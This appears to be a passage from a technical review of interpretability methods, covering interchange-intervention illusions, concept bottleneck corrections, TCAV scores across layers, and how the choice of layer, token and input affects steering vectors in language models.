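The network behaves exactly as if its input were 5. The swap took the difference between the inputs' values of h₁, which has no effect on the output, and wrote half of it into h₂, which the network does not normally use. Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion.

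They then looked for the same thing in GPT-2 small, in this case the direction that encodes which of two names came first. The sentences they used introduce two people, such as Mary and John, and end with "John gave a bottle of milk to", which the model completes with "Mary". They measured the percentage by which a swap reduced the gap between the model's scores for the two names. A reduction of more than 100% means that the average preference reversed.

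| Site | Part swapped | Gap removed | Predictions flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP, layer 8 | Everything | −8% | 0.0% |
| | One learned direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| | The same, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Residual stream, layer 8 | Everything | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| | One learned direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| | The same, without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

In the MLP, swapping one learned direction removes almost half the gap, while swapping all 3,072 dimensions removes none of it. If the model were using information in that direction, we would expect the full swap to reduce the gap too. The MLP's output has only 768 dimensions, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its internal activation have no effect on later computation. Deleting the part of the learned direction that lies in those dimensions removes most of its effect. In the residual stream, the learned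 direction keeps most of its effect under the same test.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, deny that these cases are illusions. They apply the deletion test to h₃, the direction everyone agrees is correct in the toy network. The part of h₃ that can affect the output is (0, 0.4, 0.2). By their calculation, swapping along this part gives 1.8 instead of 5, so the correct direction also fails the test.

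That calculation assumes the shortened direction keeps its reduced length. If we rescale it to length 1, as the formula for a swap requires, the output is 5 again. But the misleading direction also gives 5, so the test still doesn't work. Only one direction in the toy network affects its single output, so every candidate reduces to the same direction. The toy example therefore shows how a swap can mislead, but not whether the deletion test detects it.

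The critics' other objections are stronger. A swap that moves a probability from 0.505 to 0.5025 removes about half the gap without changing any prediction, so they read the 4.2% in the MLP as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components often contribute to one signal, and that three with this much effect would together change the prediction. But in another experiment, on factual recall, Makelov and colleagues fitted a direction to a single pair of facts and evaluated it on the same pair. The critics are surely right that such a direction may do no more than produce one answer, and that researchers should fit on many examples and test on others.

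The two teams mostly disagree about what to call the result. Both find that the residual stream at layer 8 encodes the order of the names, while the MLP hardly does. The reply also shows that a site can be too narrow because it includes too few attention heads. Swapping along a direction within any single head in that layer gave an interchange accuracy of 0%, and a direction across the two most important heads gave less than 20%. A direction across the output of the whole attention block gave about 48%. Each swap changes only one dimension, but the information is spread over many heads, so accuracy depends on which heads the direction spans.

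Comparing a swap along one direction with a swap of the whole component takes little extra work. If swapping the one direction has a large effect and swapping the whole component has none, the large effect probably doesn't reflect how the network normally works.

### Correcting named concepts

Concept bottleneck models don't require a search for directions, because they first predict a list of concepts from the input, such as a bird's wing colour and bill shape, and then predict the label from that list. A person can check the input and correct a mistaken concept, and the model updates its prediction. The width of the intervention is the number of concepts corrected, and the standard evaluation plots the model's error against that number.

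How quickly error falls depends heavily on which concepts people correct first. Shin, Jo and colleagues (2023) tested this in *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models*, using photographs of birds with 112 concepts. Halving the error took 43 corrections in random order, but only 12 when they started with the concepts whose predicted probability was closest to 0.5. On a dataset of skin conditions, the best practical order started with the concepts whose correction would change the prediction most on average. No order is best everywhere. In their synthetic data, one ordering rule went from worse than random to the best usable rule when the number of similar classes increased from 1 to 10.

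Concepts often come in groups, such as all the possible wing colours, and people can correct a whole group at once. Halving the error required correcting 11 of 28 groups in random order, but 7 when the most uncertain groups were corrected first. For the same number of corrected concepts, choosing single concepts from different groups works better, presumably because concepts in the same group give overlapping information. Correcting a group could still take less effort if its options are mutually exclusive, since a person can correct all of them after looking at the wing once. Papers that plot error against the number of corrections therefore need to state whether each correction covers a concept or a group, as well as the order of the corrections.

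Correcting every concept brought the error to 0% for birds but left it at about 29% for skin conditions. Shin and colleagues reproduced this difference with synthetic data. When they hid half of the relevant concepts, about 13% error remained after they corrected all the others. The bird result also looks better than it should because researchers usually give every bird of a species the same concept labels, by majority vote, so a full set of corrections nearly identifies the species. A black tern with white underparts gets the label "black underparts", and "correcting" that concept to match the label contradicts the photograph.

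More corrections can even increase the error. When annotators can't see a feature in an image, a common practice is to set its concept to zero. This can introduce mistakes, because setting "black wing" to zero is wrong if the bird has a black wing that is hidden. When Shin and colleagues set such concepts to zero for images whose concepts the model had already predicted perfectly, the error rose to more than seven times its starting value.

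### Information that bypasses the concepts

Corrections can also fail because the concept layer contains information beyond the listed concepts. Training requires the activation for "black wing" to predict whether the wing is black, but doesn't prevent it from also containing information about the background or the bird's size. Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025) measured this leakage in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* by checking how much the layer reveals about properties outside the concept list. In one dataset of rendered objects, knowing the layer's activations removed 28% of the uncertainty about those properties, compared with 35% for a network trained without concepts.

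In one experiment, a model was trained with a penalty for anything in a concept's activation that the concept itself doesn't explain. At the strongest setting, its accuracy at naming the object's shape was 24.9%, compared with 99.9% for the original model, although both models predicted every listed concept perfectly. The original model was therefore getting most of its answers from information outside its concept list.

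A correction overwrites the whole activation, including the leaked information, usually with a standard low or high value. After enough corrections, losing the leaked information can hurt the model's predictions more than the corrected concepts help them. Almudévar and colleagues found that the error of standard models sometimes rose as more concepts were corrected. Models with a weak or moderate penalty responded best to corrections. In a dataset of animal photographs with only about 1% leakage, the error curves of all the methods were nearly the same, which fits this explanation.

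The problem can occur even when a model predicts concepts accurately. In an example from *Concept Labels Are Not Enough* (Huang, Lai and Yue, 2025, revised 2026), covering the parts of a bird relevant to certain concepts raised the scores for several of those concepts, and the model still named the species correctly. Huang and colleagues also sorted the image filters in an earlier layer into 16 groups and measured what share of the filters supporting each concept lay in its main group. For a standard model trained on birds, the average was 41%, so an intervention on only that group would, on average, miss more than half of the relevant filters. Training the filters to form tighter groups raised this to 44% and left concept accuracy almost unchanged. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the small increase may be chance. They do report that models with better-organised filters responded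 more to corrections.

### Making an ordinary network respond to corrections

An ordinary classifier has no layer of named concepts, but people can still correct it by editing its activations. Laguna, Marcinkevičs and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Concept Bottleneck Models*, need only a small set of examples with concept labels, and proceed in three steps:

1. Train a probe q to predict the concepts from the activation z at a chosen layer.
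2. Given the corrected concepts c′, find a new activation z′ that makes λ · loss(q(z′), c′) + distance(z, z′) as small as possible.
3. Run the remaining layers on z′ to get the new prediction.

The first term makes the probe's output match the correction, and the second keeps the activation close to where it was. λ controls the strength of the edit, with larger values allowing larger moves. The experimenter doesn't set the width directly, but with a linear probe and Euclidean distance, z′ can differ from z only along the probe's directions. For yes-or-no concepts, the edit therefore has at most one dimension per concept.

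This worked on an unmodified classifier of animal photographs but had little effect on chest X-ray classifiers. Laguna and colleagues therefore fine-tuned the layers after the edit to predict the correct diagnosis from the edited activations. They left the earlier layers unchanged so that the probe would still apply. Corrections then improved the X-ray classifiers more than they improved concept bottleneck models.

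Fine-tuning helps a doctor correct the classifier, but it complicates the explanation in the same way as training a proxy does, because the response now comes from a modified network. The failure before fine-tuning may be better evidence about the original network. Laguna and colleagues suspect that the original didn't rely much on the listed findings. It may instead have relied on them through directions that the probe didn't find, and an experiment with one probe at one layer can't distinguish these two explanations.

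## Why does the result depend on the layer?

Laguna and colleagues could not tell whether their X-ray classifiers ignored the listed findings or used them somewhere that one probe at one layer had missed. Testing more layers helps, but the results often differ between layers. These differences are easiest to see in image classifiers, where a popular method produces a separate result for each layer.

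### TCAV scores

To make a concept activation vector (CAV) for stripes at some layer, a researcher collects images of striped things and a set of random images, records the layer's activation a for each image, and trains a linear classifier to tell the two sets apart. The classifier learns a vector v, which is the CAV, and a number b so that v·a + b is positive for striped images and negative for random ones. These classifiers usually get 80–95% of the images right.

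Testing with CAVs, or TCAV, then measures whether a class such as "zebra" depends on the concept. Let h(a) be the score that the rest of the network gives the class when the layer's activation is a. For each image,

S = ∇h(a)·v

is the rate at which the class score changes for a tiny step along the CAV. The TCAV score is the share of the class's images for which S is positive.

The TCAV score depends only on the sign of S for each image. If four zebra images have S = 0.3, 0.2, 0.01 and −5, the score is 0.75, although the average is −1.12. As a baseline, researchers train CAVs to separate one random set of images from another, and these usually score close to 0.5. A score well above the baseline suggests that the concept counts in favour of the class, and a score well below it suggests the opposite.

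### When vectors in two layers are equivalent

Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Explainability*, worked out when CAVs from two layers have the same effect. Let f be the part of the network between the layers, so that a₂ = f(a₁). The vectors v₁ and v₂ are consistent if, for every input,

f(a₁ + v₁) = a₂ + v₂

Rearranging gives v₂ = f(a₁ + v₁) − f(a₁). The left side is a fixed vector, so the right side must be the same for every a₁. Differentiating with respect to a₁ gives f′(a₁ + v₁) = f′(a₁), which means that the derivative of f repeats with period v₁. Integrating then gives

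f(a) = g(a) + Ma + b

where g also repeats with period v₁, M is a non-zero matrix and b is a constant vector. In the subtraction g cancels, leaving v₂ = Mv₁.

A linear f meets this condition, but real networks contain nonlinear operations such as the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Suppose f is a ReLU acting on a single number, and v₁ = 2. If a₁ = 1, adding v₁ raises the output from 1 to 3. If a₁ = −1, it raises the output from 0 to 1, and if a₁ = −5, the output stays at 0. Adding the same v₁ in the first layer therefore changes the second layer by 2, 1 or 0, depending on a₁, so no single v₂ can match it.

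Almost any real network will fail a test that demands exact equality for every input, so the size of the mismatch matters more. Nicolson and colleagues measured it in ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, using steps of about 1% of the average activation length. The two layers' CAVs for "striped" matched each other better than random vectors did, but less well than the first layer's CAV matched a second-layer vector that the researchers had optimised to fit it. Even the optimised vector left some error.

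A small mismatch can reverse the sign of S. Let J be the matrix of derivatives of f for a given image. By the chain rule, a tiny step along v₁ in the earlier layer has the same effect on the class score as a step along Jv₁ in the later one. Suppose Jv₁ = (1, 0.5), the later layer's CAV is (1, 0.2), and the gradient of the class score there is (−1, 3). The cosine similarity between Jv₁ and the later CAV is 0.96, but S is +0.5 for Jv₁ and −0.4 for the later CAV.

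### Adjacent layers with opposite scores

Nicolson and colleagues found such reversals in practice. They generated images of coloured, textured shapes and trained a six-layer network to recognise classes such as "solid red squares". The shape CAVs were more than 93% accurate in every layer they analysed. Yet for the "solid red squares" class, the TCAV score for "cross" was above the baseline in the fourth layer and below it in the fifth. Someone who tested only the fourth layer would have reported that crosses make the network more likely to predict "solid red squares". The researchers defined the class themselves, so we know that crosses shouldn't have this effect, but an ordinary photo classifier wouldn't allow such a check.

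In ResNet-50, CAVs for "striped" were more than 96% accurate in every layer tested. The CAV from a late layer indicated that stripes count in favour of both "tiger" and "leopard", while those from earlier layers indicated no sensitivity to stripes. Leopards have spots, so the late CAV may represent something broader, such as patterned fur. Nicolson and colleagues suspect that CAVs in different layers capture different parts of a concept. When they generated images to match the CAVs for "car", the early layers produced box-like shapes and the later ones recognisable sections of cars.

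The quantity |2p − 1| measures how much the layers agree on each pair of a concept and a class, where p is the share of layers that score above the baseline. It is 1 if all the layers agree and 0 if they split evenly. It averaged 0.84 for the synthetic images and 0.87 for ResNet-50. If each of eight layers were equally likely to fall above or below the baseline, independently of the others, the average would be about 0.27, so the layers agree much more than chance would predict. Even so, 23% of the synthetic pairs and 14% of the ResNet-50 pairs scored 0.5 or less, which with eight layers means that at least two disagree with the rest.

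Scores from different layers can be hard to interpret whether they agree or disagree. In a melanoma classifier, a ruler in the photograph counted in favour of cancer at an earlier layer and against it at the last convolutional layer, although the two CAVs differed in accuracy by less than one percentage point. Nicolson and colleagues avoid the last convolutional layer elsewhere because its gradient is the same for every image, which forces each CAV's score to be 0 or 1. Their scores for several clinical concepts did agree across layers, but those CAVs were only 50–75% accurate, and the one for "regular vascular structures" most resembled the one for "irregular vascular structures". The researchers concluded that they could not interpret those scores despite their agreement.

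### Position within the image

A convolutional layer computes a grid of activations, with one group of numbers for each location in the image. A CAV covers the whole grid, so it can give some locations more weight than others. Nicolson and colleagues measured each location's weight as the length of the part of the CAV at that location. CAVs trained on images with stripes only on the left had almost no length on the right, so the right side of the grid contributed almost nothing to their TCAV scores.

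They then trained a network on classes that depend on position, such as "striped triangles on the left". For this class, the CAV for stripes on the left scored high, while the CAV for stripes on the right often did not differ from the baseline. A single score for "stripes" would have hidden this difference. In ResNet-50, at least one concept for the class "anemone fish" also scored above the baseline in one part of the image and below it in another. Scores in a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches, also depended on position, but more weakly.

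A concept's position in the image can also affect which layer to choose. In the melanoma classifier, CAVs for dark corners and dark borders became less accurate in later layers, probably because those layers keep less information about location. Nicolson and colleagues generally prefer late layers, where most concepts are easier to classify, but an earlier layer may be better for a concept defined by its position. Their CAVs for dark borders also gave most weight to the top border. Randomly flipping the training images made the CAVs more accurate but hardly changed this pattern, so the network itself may represent the top border differently from the others.

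### Three reasons a layer may not respond

Suppose a language model gets the prompt "The opposite of hot is", which it should complete with "cold". An intervention at the final token, "is", can fail for three reasons.

At an early layer, the concept may not have formed yet. The activation at "is" initially contains nothing about "hot", and after attention heads bring that information over, the model still has to work out the opposite. If the activation contains nothing about the answer, removing the answer's direction has no effect, and swapping that direction with another prompt's transfers nothing. Adding a vector can still introduce the concept if later layers respond to it.

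Alternatively, the concept may be present in a form that later layers don't turn into the output. Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, split the effect of adding a small vector v into three factors:

change in the concept's probability ≈ σ(Jv) × σ(r) × corr(r, Jv)

J contains the derivatives of the output scores with respect to the activation, so Jv is the change in every token's score. The vector r has a 1 for each token that expresses the concept and a 0 for all others. The standard deviations σ and the correlation both weight each token by its current probability.

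The first factor, capacity, measures how much the step changes the output overall. The second, responsiveness, depends on how likely the concept's tokens are before the step. If their total probability is P, responsiveness equals √(P(1 − P)), which is 0.5 when P = 0.5 and about 0.1 when P = 0.01. The third, alignment, measures whether the change favours the concept's tokens over others, and it can be negative. Responsiveness doesn't involve J, so for a given prompt it is the same at every layer. Differences between layers must therefore come from capacity and alignment, at least for small steps.

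In four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the output was sensitive to the equivalent of only 8–13 directions in early layers and 37–97 in later ones, out of several thousand dimensions. A direction that reveals the concept can easily lie mostly outside this set. When the number of directions the output was sensitive to (the capacity) was low, steering lost 84% of its effect.

The remaining possibility is that other tokens already have the information. Attention heads copy information without erasing it from the source token, so a probe can still read the concept there after that token has stopped affecting the answer. *Causal interventions expose implicit situation models for commonsense language understanding* (2023) describes this in a model that uses one word of context to decide which of two nouns a pronoun refers to. Changing the context word's activation in early layers switched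 the answer, but the effect began to fade around layer 9. Changing the two nouns' activations had no significant effect until layer 9. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2023) reports a similar transfer when models recall facts. Information about the subject reaches the last token in the upper layers, and by then the subject's activation encodes many related words, such as "Marvel" and "Stark" for "Iron Man".

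Later layers can also undo a change that initially works. *Stories in Space* (2026) steered at the one layer where its probes worked best, and the effect disappeared within a few layers without changing the model's behaviour. When it steered a range of layers, the effect lasted to the output.

### Predicting the layer from the output head

Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, proposes a cheap way to find layers where steering will work. A language model turns its final activation into next-token scores with a component called the output head. The head expects a vector of the same length as the activation at any layer, so one can apply it early and see which token would come first, a technique known as the logit lens. Billa's measure for layer ℓ is

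A_lin(ℓ) = share of prompts for which the head, applied at layer ℓ, ranks the correct token first

Billa also trained a small non-linear network at each layer to adjust the activation before it is passed to the head. If the head produces the right answer only with this adjustment, the information is present at that layer but not yet in the form the head uses.

The steering experiments used differences of means. For sequence prompts such as "Monday, Tuesday, Wednesday,", Billa subtracted the mean activation on the other prompts from the mean on prompts whose answer was "November", then added the resulting vector to the activations on the other prompts to make "November" more likely. The table gives results for Gemma-2-2B, which has 26 layers. The last two columns show how much steering raised the probability of the target word.

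| Type of prompt | Trained network passes 50% | A_lin passes 10% | Highest A_lin | Effect at that layer | Effect at layer 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequences | Layer 1 | Layer 19 | 0.71 (layer 24) | +0.157 | 0.000 |
| Geography | Layer 7 | Layer 22 | 0.28 (layer 25) | +0.003 | 0.000 |
| Arithmetic | Layer 11 | Layer 21 | 0.69 (layer 23) | +0.239 | +0.006 |
| Opposites, plurals and tenses | Layer 19 | Layer 18 | 0.51 (layer 24) | +0.386 | 0.000 |
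| Analogies | Layer 20 | Layer 17 | 0.45 (layer 24) | +0.191 | 0.000 |

Steering at the middle layer, a common default, did almost nothing. Billa argues that this is because the answers are present at that depth but not in a form the output head can use. The first three rows of the table support this. In the other two, the trained network didn't reach 50% until layer 19 or 20, so the answer may not have formed by layer 13.

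The middle layer also failed when Billa tried to steer prompts about London toward "Paris". Steering at layer 13 of Gemma did not change the completion of "Big Ben is located in", while steering at layer 22 changed it to "the heart of Paris, France". In OLMo-2-1B, which has 16 layers, steering had no effect at layer 8 but worked at layer 13. But when Billa steered a small Llama model away from refusing requests, steering worked from the middle layer onward.

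Billa then compared 24 concepts with two possible answers each, such as "mammal" or "bird". The rank correlation between a concept's highest A_lin and its largest steering effect was between 0.86 and 0.91 in five models. Part of this correlation comes from concepts that the head never detects, because steering them also tends to have no effect. Among concepts with an A_lin above 0.1, the correlation was still at least 0.84 in three models, but only about 0.5 in the other two. Even or odd numbers were an exception, because their A_lin reached 0.27 but steering raised the target's probability by less than 0.01.

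The evidence that A_lin can pick the right layer within a concept is weaker. A_lin and the steering effect both increase with depth, so they would correlate even if neither influenced the other. After Billa controlled for depth, the correlation was 0.51, which accounts for about a quarter of the remaining variation. Even this may be too high, because both quantities stay near zero for many layers and then jump, and a linear adjustment for depth doesn't remove a shared jump. Always steering at layer 24, without using A_lin, would have achieved at least 79% of the best possible effect for every type of prompt. For geography, A_lin chose the final layer, where steering barely worked, and it picked the right layer only after Billa excluded that one.

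### A study in which early layers work best

Sakata, Ito and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, found almost the opposite. They studied how models represent hierarchies, such as cities within countries or species within families. For each parent category, they estimated a direction in the activations of its members. To move Paris from France to Germany, they changed the activation at the last token of "Paris":

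h ← h + β‖h‖(v_Germany − v_France)

The factor ‖h‖ makes β set the size of the edit relative to the size of h, although the edit's size also depends on the length of the difference between the two vectors. An edit succeeds if the model then gives "Germany" a higher probability than "France", and the causality score is the share of edits that succeed. The researchers varied which of the 32 layers in Llama 3.1 8B they edited.

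| Layers edited | Causality score |
|---|---|
| All | 0.56 |
| 1–10 | 0.40 |
| 12–21 | 0.04 |
| 21–30 | 0.002 |

Random directions of the same length, added at every layer, scored 0.0014, so editing layers 21–30 had about as little effect as random edits. Sakata and colleagues suggest that the information has already reached other tokens by then. This is plausible because their prompt gives the item's name first, then a list of possible parents and the word "Answer:". An edit at the name can affect the answer only if later tokens read the name's activation after the edit.

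The researchers estimated the directions at layer 12 and used them at every layer they edited. The directions may fit layers 21–30 badly, but that can't explain the poor result for layers 12–21, which include layer 12. The researchers also tuned the edit strength, β, for editing all the layers together, so a different value might have changed the comparison. The later edits seem to help when combined with the earlier ones, since editing every layer worked better than editing only the first ten.

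*What's in a Name?* (2026) studies how language models guess what a drug does from parts of its name. It uses a separate direction learned for each layer, which avoids the problem of reusing one across layers. A direction learned at layer 8 changed up to 84% of the answers, and layer 10 gave similar results. A direction learned at layer 23 and applied there had almost no effect.

### Why the two studies disagree

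The two studies change different tokens and measure different outputs.

| | Billa | Sakata and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Token | The last one in the prompt | The last one in the item's name |
| Text after that token | Only the answer | The options and "Answer:" |
| Layers changed at once | One | Ten, or all 32 |
| Output measured | Rise in the target word's probability | Whether the new parent beats the old one |
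| Most effective layers | 22–24 of 26 | 1–10 of 32 |

The choice of token probably matters most. The output head reads the last token's activation, so a vector added there in a late layer can reach the head almost directly. Billa explains the success of steering this way. The name "Paris" in the middle of a prompt has no such direct route, so a change made there after the attention heads have finished reading the name is too late to affect the output.

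*For What Reason?* (2026) comes closest to a direct test, because it varies the token within one model. The task depends on whether a sentence contains "so", which signals a consequence, or "yet", which signals a contrast. Swapping attention outputs in early-to-middle layers affected the model's answer when done at that word, and swapping them in later middle layers affected it when done at the last token. Swapping a layer's complete output at the last token made little difference in the lower layers and flipped the answer around layer 15. *SCAN* (2026) describes a matching pattern for factual questions, in which the important features are mostly at the end of the subject's name in shallow layers and at the last token in middle-to-deep layers.

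The two studies measure output differently, which may widen the gap between their results. Suppose an early edit raises the probability of "Germany" from 0.0001 to 0.001 and lowers that of "France" to 0.0005. Sakata and colleagues would count this as a success, but on Billa's measure the effect would be only 0.0009. Some early layers that look inactive in Billa's results might show an effect if the test compared the probabilities of two answers.

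A late effect at the last token is also weaker evidence of how the model uses a concept than an early effect at the name. After the final layer, the model's next word depends entirely on the last token's activation, so a large enough change there will always change the answer. Making the model say "Paris" by editing layer 22 of 26 may therefore differ little from raising the score of the word "Paris" directly. But if editing "Paris" in the first ten layers makes the model place it in Germany, the later layers must have used the new information to choose an answer.

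Some concepts are not tied to a single name. In *Mechanistic Decoding of Cognitive Constructs in Large Language Models*, Shou and Guan (2026) studied how eight models judge jealousy in short scenarios and found that the relevant representations became stable in the middle-to-late layers. Judging jealousy depends on comparing two people's success and on how much the domain matters to one of them, so the model may have to process the whole scenario before it can represent the result. *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* (2026) likewise reports that the effective layers depend heavily on the concept, and warns that testing every concept at one fixed layer can make steering look unreliable when it would work at another. The next section covers whether the effective layers also vary between individual inputs.

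### Readable layers and effective layers

The layer where a probe is most accurate can be a poor place to steer, although researchers often choose layers this way. In Billa's experiments, probes got more than 93% accuracy at every layer of Gemma, including early layers where steering had no effect. For sequences, steering at the probe's best layer raised the probability of the target word by 0.004, compared with 0.350 at the best layer for steering. A linear classifier can separate two groups in many ways when activations have 2,304 dimensions, and it may use differences that don't affect the model's output. The gap was smaller for arithmetic, where the effect was 0.113 at the probe's best layer and 0.130 at the best layer for steering.

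Results in speech recognition are similarly mixed. In *A Probe Shift Is Not a Fairness Fix*, Bourrel, Issam and Spanakis (2026) tried to reduce recognition errors for some groups of speakers by steering the model's activations for their speech toward its activations for groups with fewer errors. In Whisper, the probe for the speaker's sex worked best at layer 9, but steering worked best at layer 23. Across layers, probe accuracy had no correlation with the benefit of steering. In HuBERT, the probe for age worked best at layer 13 and steering at layer 12, and the correlation was 0.64. All the improvements that Bourrel and colleagues retested were smaller than 0.7 percentage points, so some of the "best" steering layers may be best only by chance.

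Their experiments also show that changing a probe's output does not necessarily affect the model's performance on its task. In a third model, Wav2Vec2, steering at layer 4 raised the share of male speakers that the next layer's probe classified as female from 8% to almost 100%. By the last layer, the share was 41% with steering and 40% without, and the steered model made slightly more errors. In Whisper, a similar shift lasted to the end of the encoder, the part of the model that processes the sound, but the error rate fell by only 0.24 points.

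The choice of layer doesn't always explain why edits fail to change a concept that can be read from the activations. In Qwen3 14B, Sakata and colleagues could identify an organism's parent from its activation about 76% of the time, but only 12% of their edits worked, even though they edited every layer. The choice of direction can also cause failures. Shafran and Geva trained probes that could use only directions to which the output is sensitive. These probes detected concepts almost as well as ordinary ones, with a loss of 3%, but their median steering effect was 17–118% larger, depending on the model. Two directions at the same layer can therefore reveal a concept about equally well but differ greatly in how much they change the output. If steering fails at a layer where a probe succeeds, researchers should try other directions, layers and tokens before concluding that the model doesn't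 use the concept.

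## Is there one best layer and token position for all inputs?

Most of the experiments in the previous section steered every input at the same layer and evaluated that layer by its average effect. The average can be good even when the vector has the opposite of the intended effect on some inputs. Detecting these cases requires a measure that can be computed for a single input.

### Steerability

Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, introduced such a measure. They gave two chat models, Llama-2-7B and Qwen-1.5-14B, questions with two possible answers, one of which expresses a behaviour such as narcissism or willingness to accept a new goal. The model's preference is

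m = (score of the answer that shows the behaviour) − (score of the other answer)

They added αv at the last token of the prompt for seven values of α from −1.5 to 1.5, and fitted a straight line to m against α. The slope of the line is the steerability. If m is −1 at α = −1, 0.5 at α = 0 and 2 at α = 1, the steerability is 1.5, so each unit of α multiplies the odds of the chosen behaviour by e^1.5, or about 4.5. A negative slope means that adding the vector makes the behaviour less likely, the opposite of the intended effect.

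Steerability varied widely between inputs, even for a single behaviour. In several of the 40 datasets, the slope was negative for almost half the questions. The answer format explained part of this variation. Tan and colleagues had balanced the data so that the behaviour appeared equally often under "A" and "B", and under "Yes" and "No". Steering still worked better for some behaviours when the intended answer was "B", and for others when it was "A". In many datasets, most of the variation remained unexplained.

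In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) looked for ways to predict how reliably steering works. Steering had the opposite of the intended effect on about a third of their test questions, ranging from 3% to 50% across 36 datasets. A difference-of-means vector is the average of the activation differences for each training question. When these differences pointed in similar directions, steering was stronger and backfired less often. Steering also worked better when the activations for the two kinds of answer were well separated along the vector. The prompts used to build the vector mattered less. Vectors from seven prompt formats steered about equally well on average, even though their cosine similarities were as low as 0.07.

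*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025, master's thesis) concludes that steering is unreliable when a single direction poorly approximates how the model represents the behaviour. However, Braun and colleagues steered only at layer 13. For some of the questions where steering moved the model's answers the wrong way, it might have worked as intended at another layer.

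### A different layer for each input

Gadgil, Lin and Lee (2026), in *Where to Steer*, tested this on 13 of the datasets with the same two models. They measured each question's steerability at every layer, then compared its best layer with the fixed layer that had the highest average for the dataset. Using each question's best layer instead of the fixed one raised steerability by 55% in Llama and 86% in Qwen. On average, the two layers were 3.8 layers apart in Llama, which has 32 layers, and 6.5 apart in Qwen, which has 40.

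Tan and colleagues had found the best layer to be very consistent across datasets, and used layer 13 for Llama and layer 21 for Qwen throughout. The two findings are compatible because datasets can have similar averages even when their individual questions vary a lot.

Gadgil and colleagues also constructed a small network in which no single layer works for every input. Each activation has two numbers, and the second layer applies a ReLU. The difference of means is (1, −6) at layer 1 and (1, 4) at layer 2. If the activation at layer 2 is (p, q), the behaviour score is

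score = 2p − 1 + g(q)

The function g falls from 0 to −3 as q goes from 0 to 4, and stays at −3 until q = 12. It then rises, reaching 0 at q = 16 and 3 at q = 20.

| Input | Activation at layer 1 | Score without steering | Steered at layer 1 | Steered at layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| t₁ | (1, −32) | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| t₂ | (1, 16) | 1 | 0 | 6 |
| t₃ | (0, −8) | −1 | 1 | −2 |
| t₄ | (0, 16) | −1 | −2 | 4 |

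For t₁ and t₃, the second number is already negative, so the ReLU sets it to zero whether or not steering at layer 1 lowers it by 6. Only the helpful increase in the first number passes through the ReLU. Steering at layer 2 instead raises q from 0 to 4, where g is at its lowest. For t₂ and t₄, steering at layer 1 lowers q from 16 to 10, which is also in the dip, while steering at layer 2 raises it to 20.

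Steering at the wrong layer gives a worse result for every input than not steering at all. The example depends on the dip in g. If g were a straight line, the same layer would be best for all four inputs. The example proves that the best layer can depend on the input, but not that this is common in real models.

Using this variation in practice requires knowing the best layer before steering. Gadgil and colleagues convert each prompt to a vector with an existing text-embedding model, then train a small neural network to predict the best layer from that vector. They label the training data by testing every layer on 400 questions per dataset. On held-out questions, the predicted layers raised average steerability from 1.26 to 1.50 in Llama and from 1.49 to 1.68 in Qwen. The share of questions with a positive slope rose from 75% to 85% in Llama, but only from 83% to 85% in Qwen.

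### How much of the gain is real?

The predictor's gains are about 19% and 12%, compared with 55% and 86% for the best layer in hindsight. Some of the gap is prediction error, which more training data might reduce. But the larger figures also overstate what any predictor could achieve, because they use the highest of 32 or 40 slopes for each question. This creates the same kind of bias as choosing the site on the test reviews did for the restaurant classifiers. The model's scores for a fixed prompt contain no sampling noise, but a layer can still be best because of a question's exact wording or answer order. The predictor's held-out gains are therefore a better estimate of what choosing a layer for each question can achieve.

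Even those gains may have little to do with where the model represents the behaviour. *Deployable Per-Instance Multi-Layer Activation Steering for Large Language Models* (Nelwan and Wicaksono, 2026) steered two 8-billion-parameter models at three layers at once, using yes-or-no questions about six personality traits. One method predicts a ranking of the layers for each question. A simpler one predicts only whether "Yes" or "No" fits the trait, then uses one of two fixed sets of layers. The table shows how much steering raised the probability of the answer that fits the trait, in percentage points averaged over the six traits. It leaves out questions where the model was already at least 99% confident in that answer.

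| Layers steered | Llama | Aya |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed set for all questions | 25.4 | 15.9 |
| Two fixed sets, chosen by the predicted answer | 30.1 | 20.8 |
| Layers predicted for each question | 30.3 | 15.3 |
| Best layers for each question, in hindsight | 32.5 | 21.7 |

In Llama, knowing whether the answer is yes or no gives nearly all the benefit of choosing layers for each question. In Aya, using two fixed sets of layers works clearly better than predicting layers for each question, although these averages cover only 120 questions. Finding the two sets took far more computation than the predictions. When both methods used the same amount of computation, the fixed sets still did better in all 12 comparisons in Aya but did worse in 8 of 12 in Llama.

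These results fit the biases that Tan and colleagues found. If a vector works better for "Yes" at one layer and for "No" at another, the best layer will vary between questions even if the model represents the trait at the same depth in all of them.

Nelwan and Wicaksono argue that the best layers for a question depend on more than its answer, because each question's own best layers outperformed those of another question with the same answer. But they found each question's best layers by trying every possible set of three layers, so no other set could have done better on that question. The comparison would have been more informative if they had chosen the layers using one wording of a question and tested them on another wording.

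### Choosing a layer without testing them all

Testing every layer takes many runs of the model, so some methods score layers using only the activations already collected to build the steering vectors. LayerNavigator, for example, scores each layer by adding a measure of how well the two groups of activations separate along the steering vector to a measure of how closely the differences between individual pairs of activations align with it. Braun and colleagues found that these two properties predict which behaviours are steerable, and LayerNavigator relies on the assumption that they also predict which layers are steerable.

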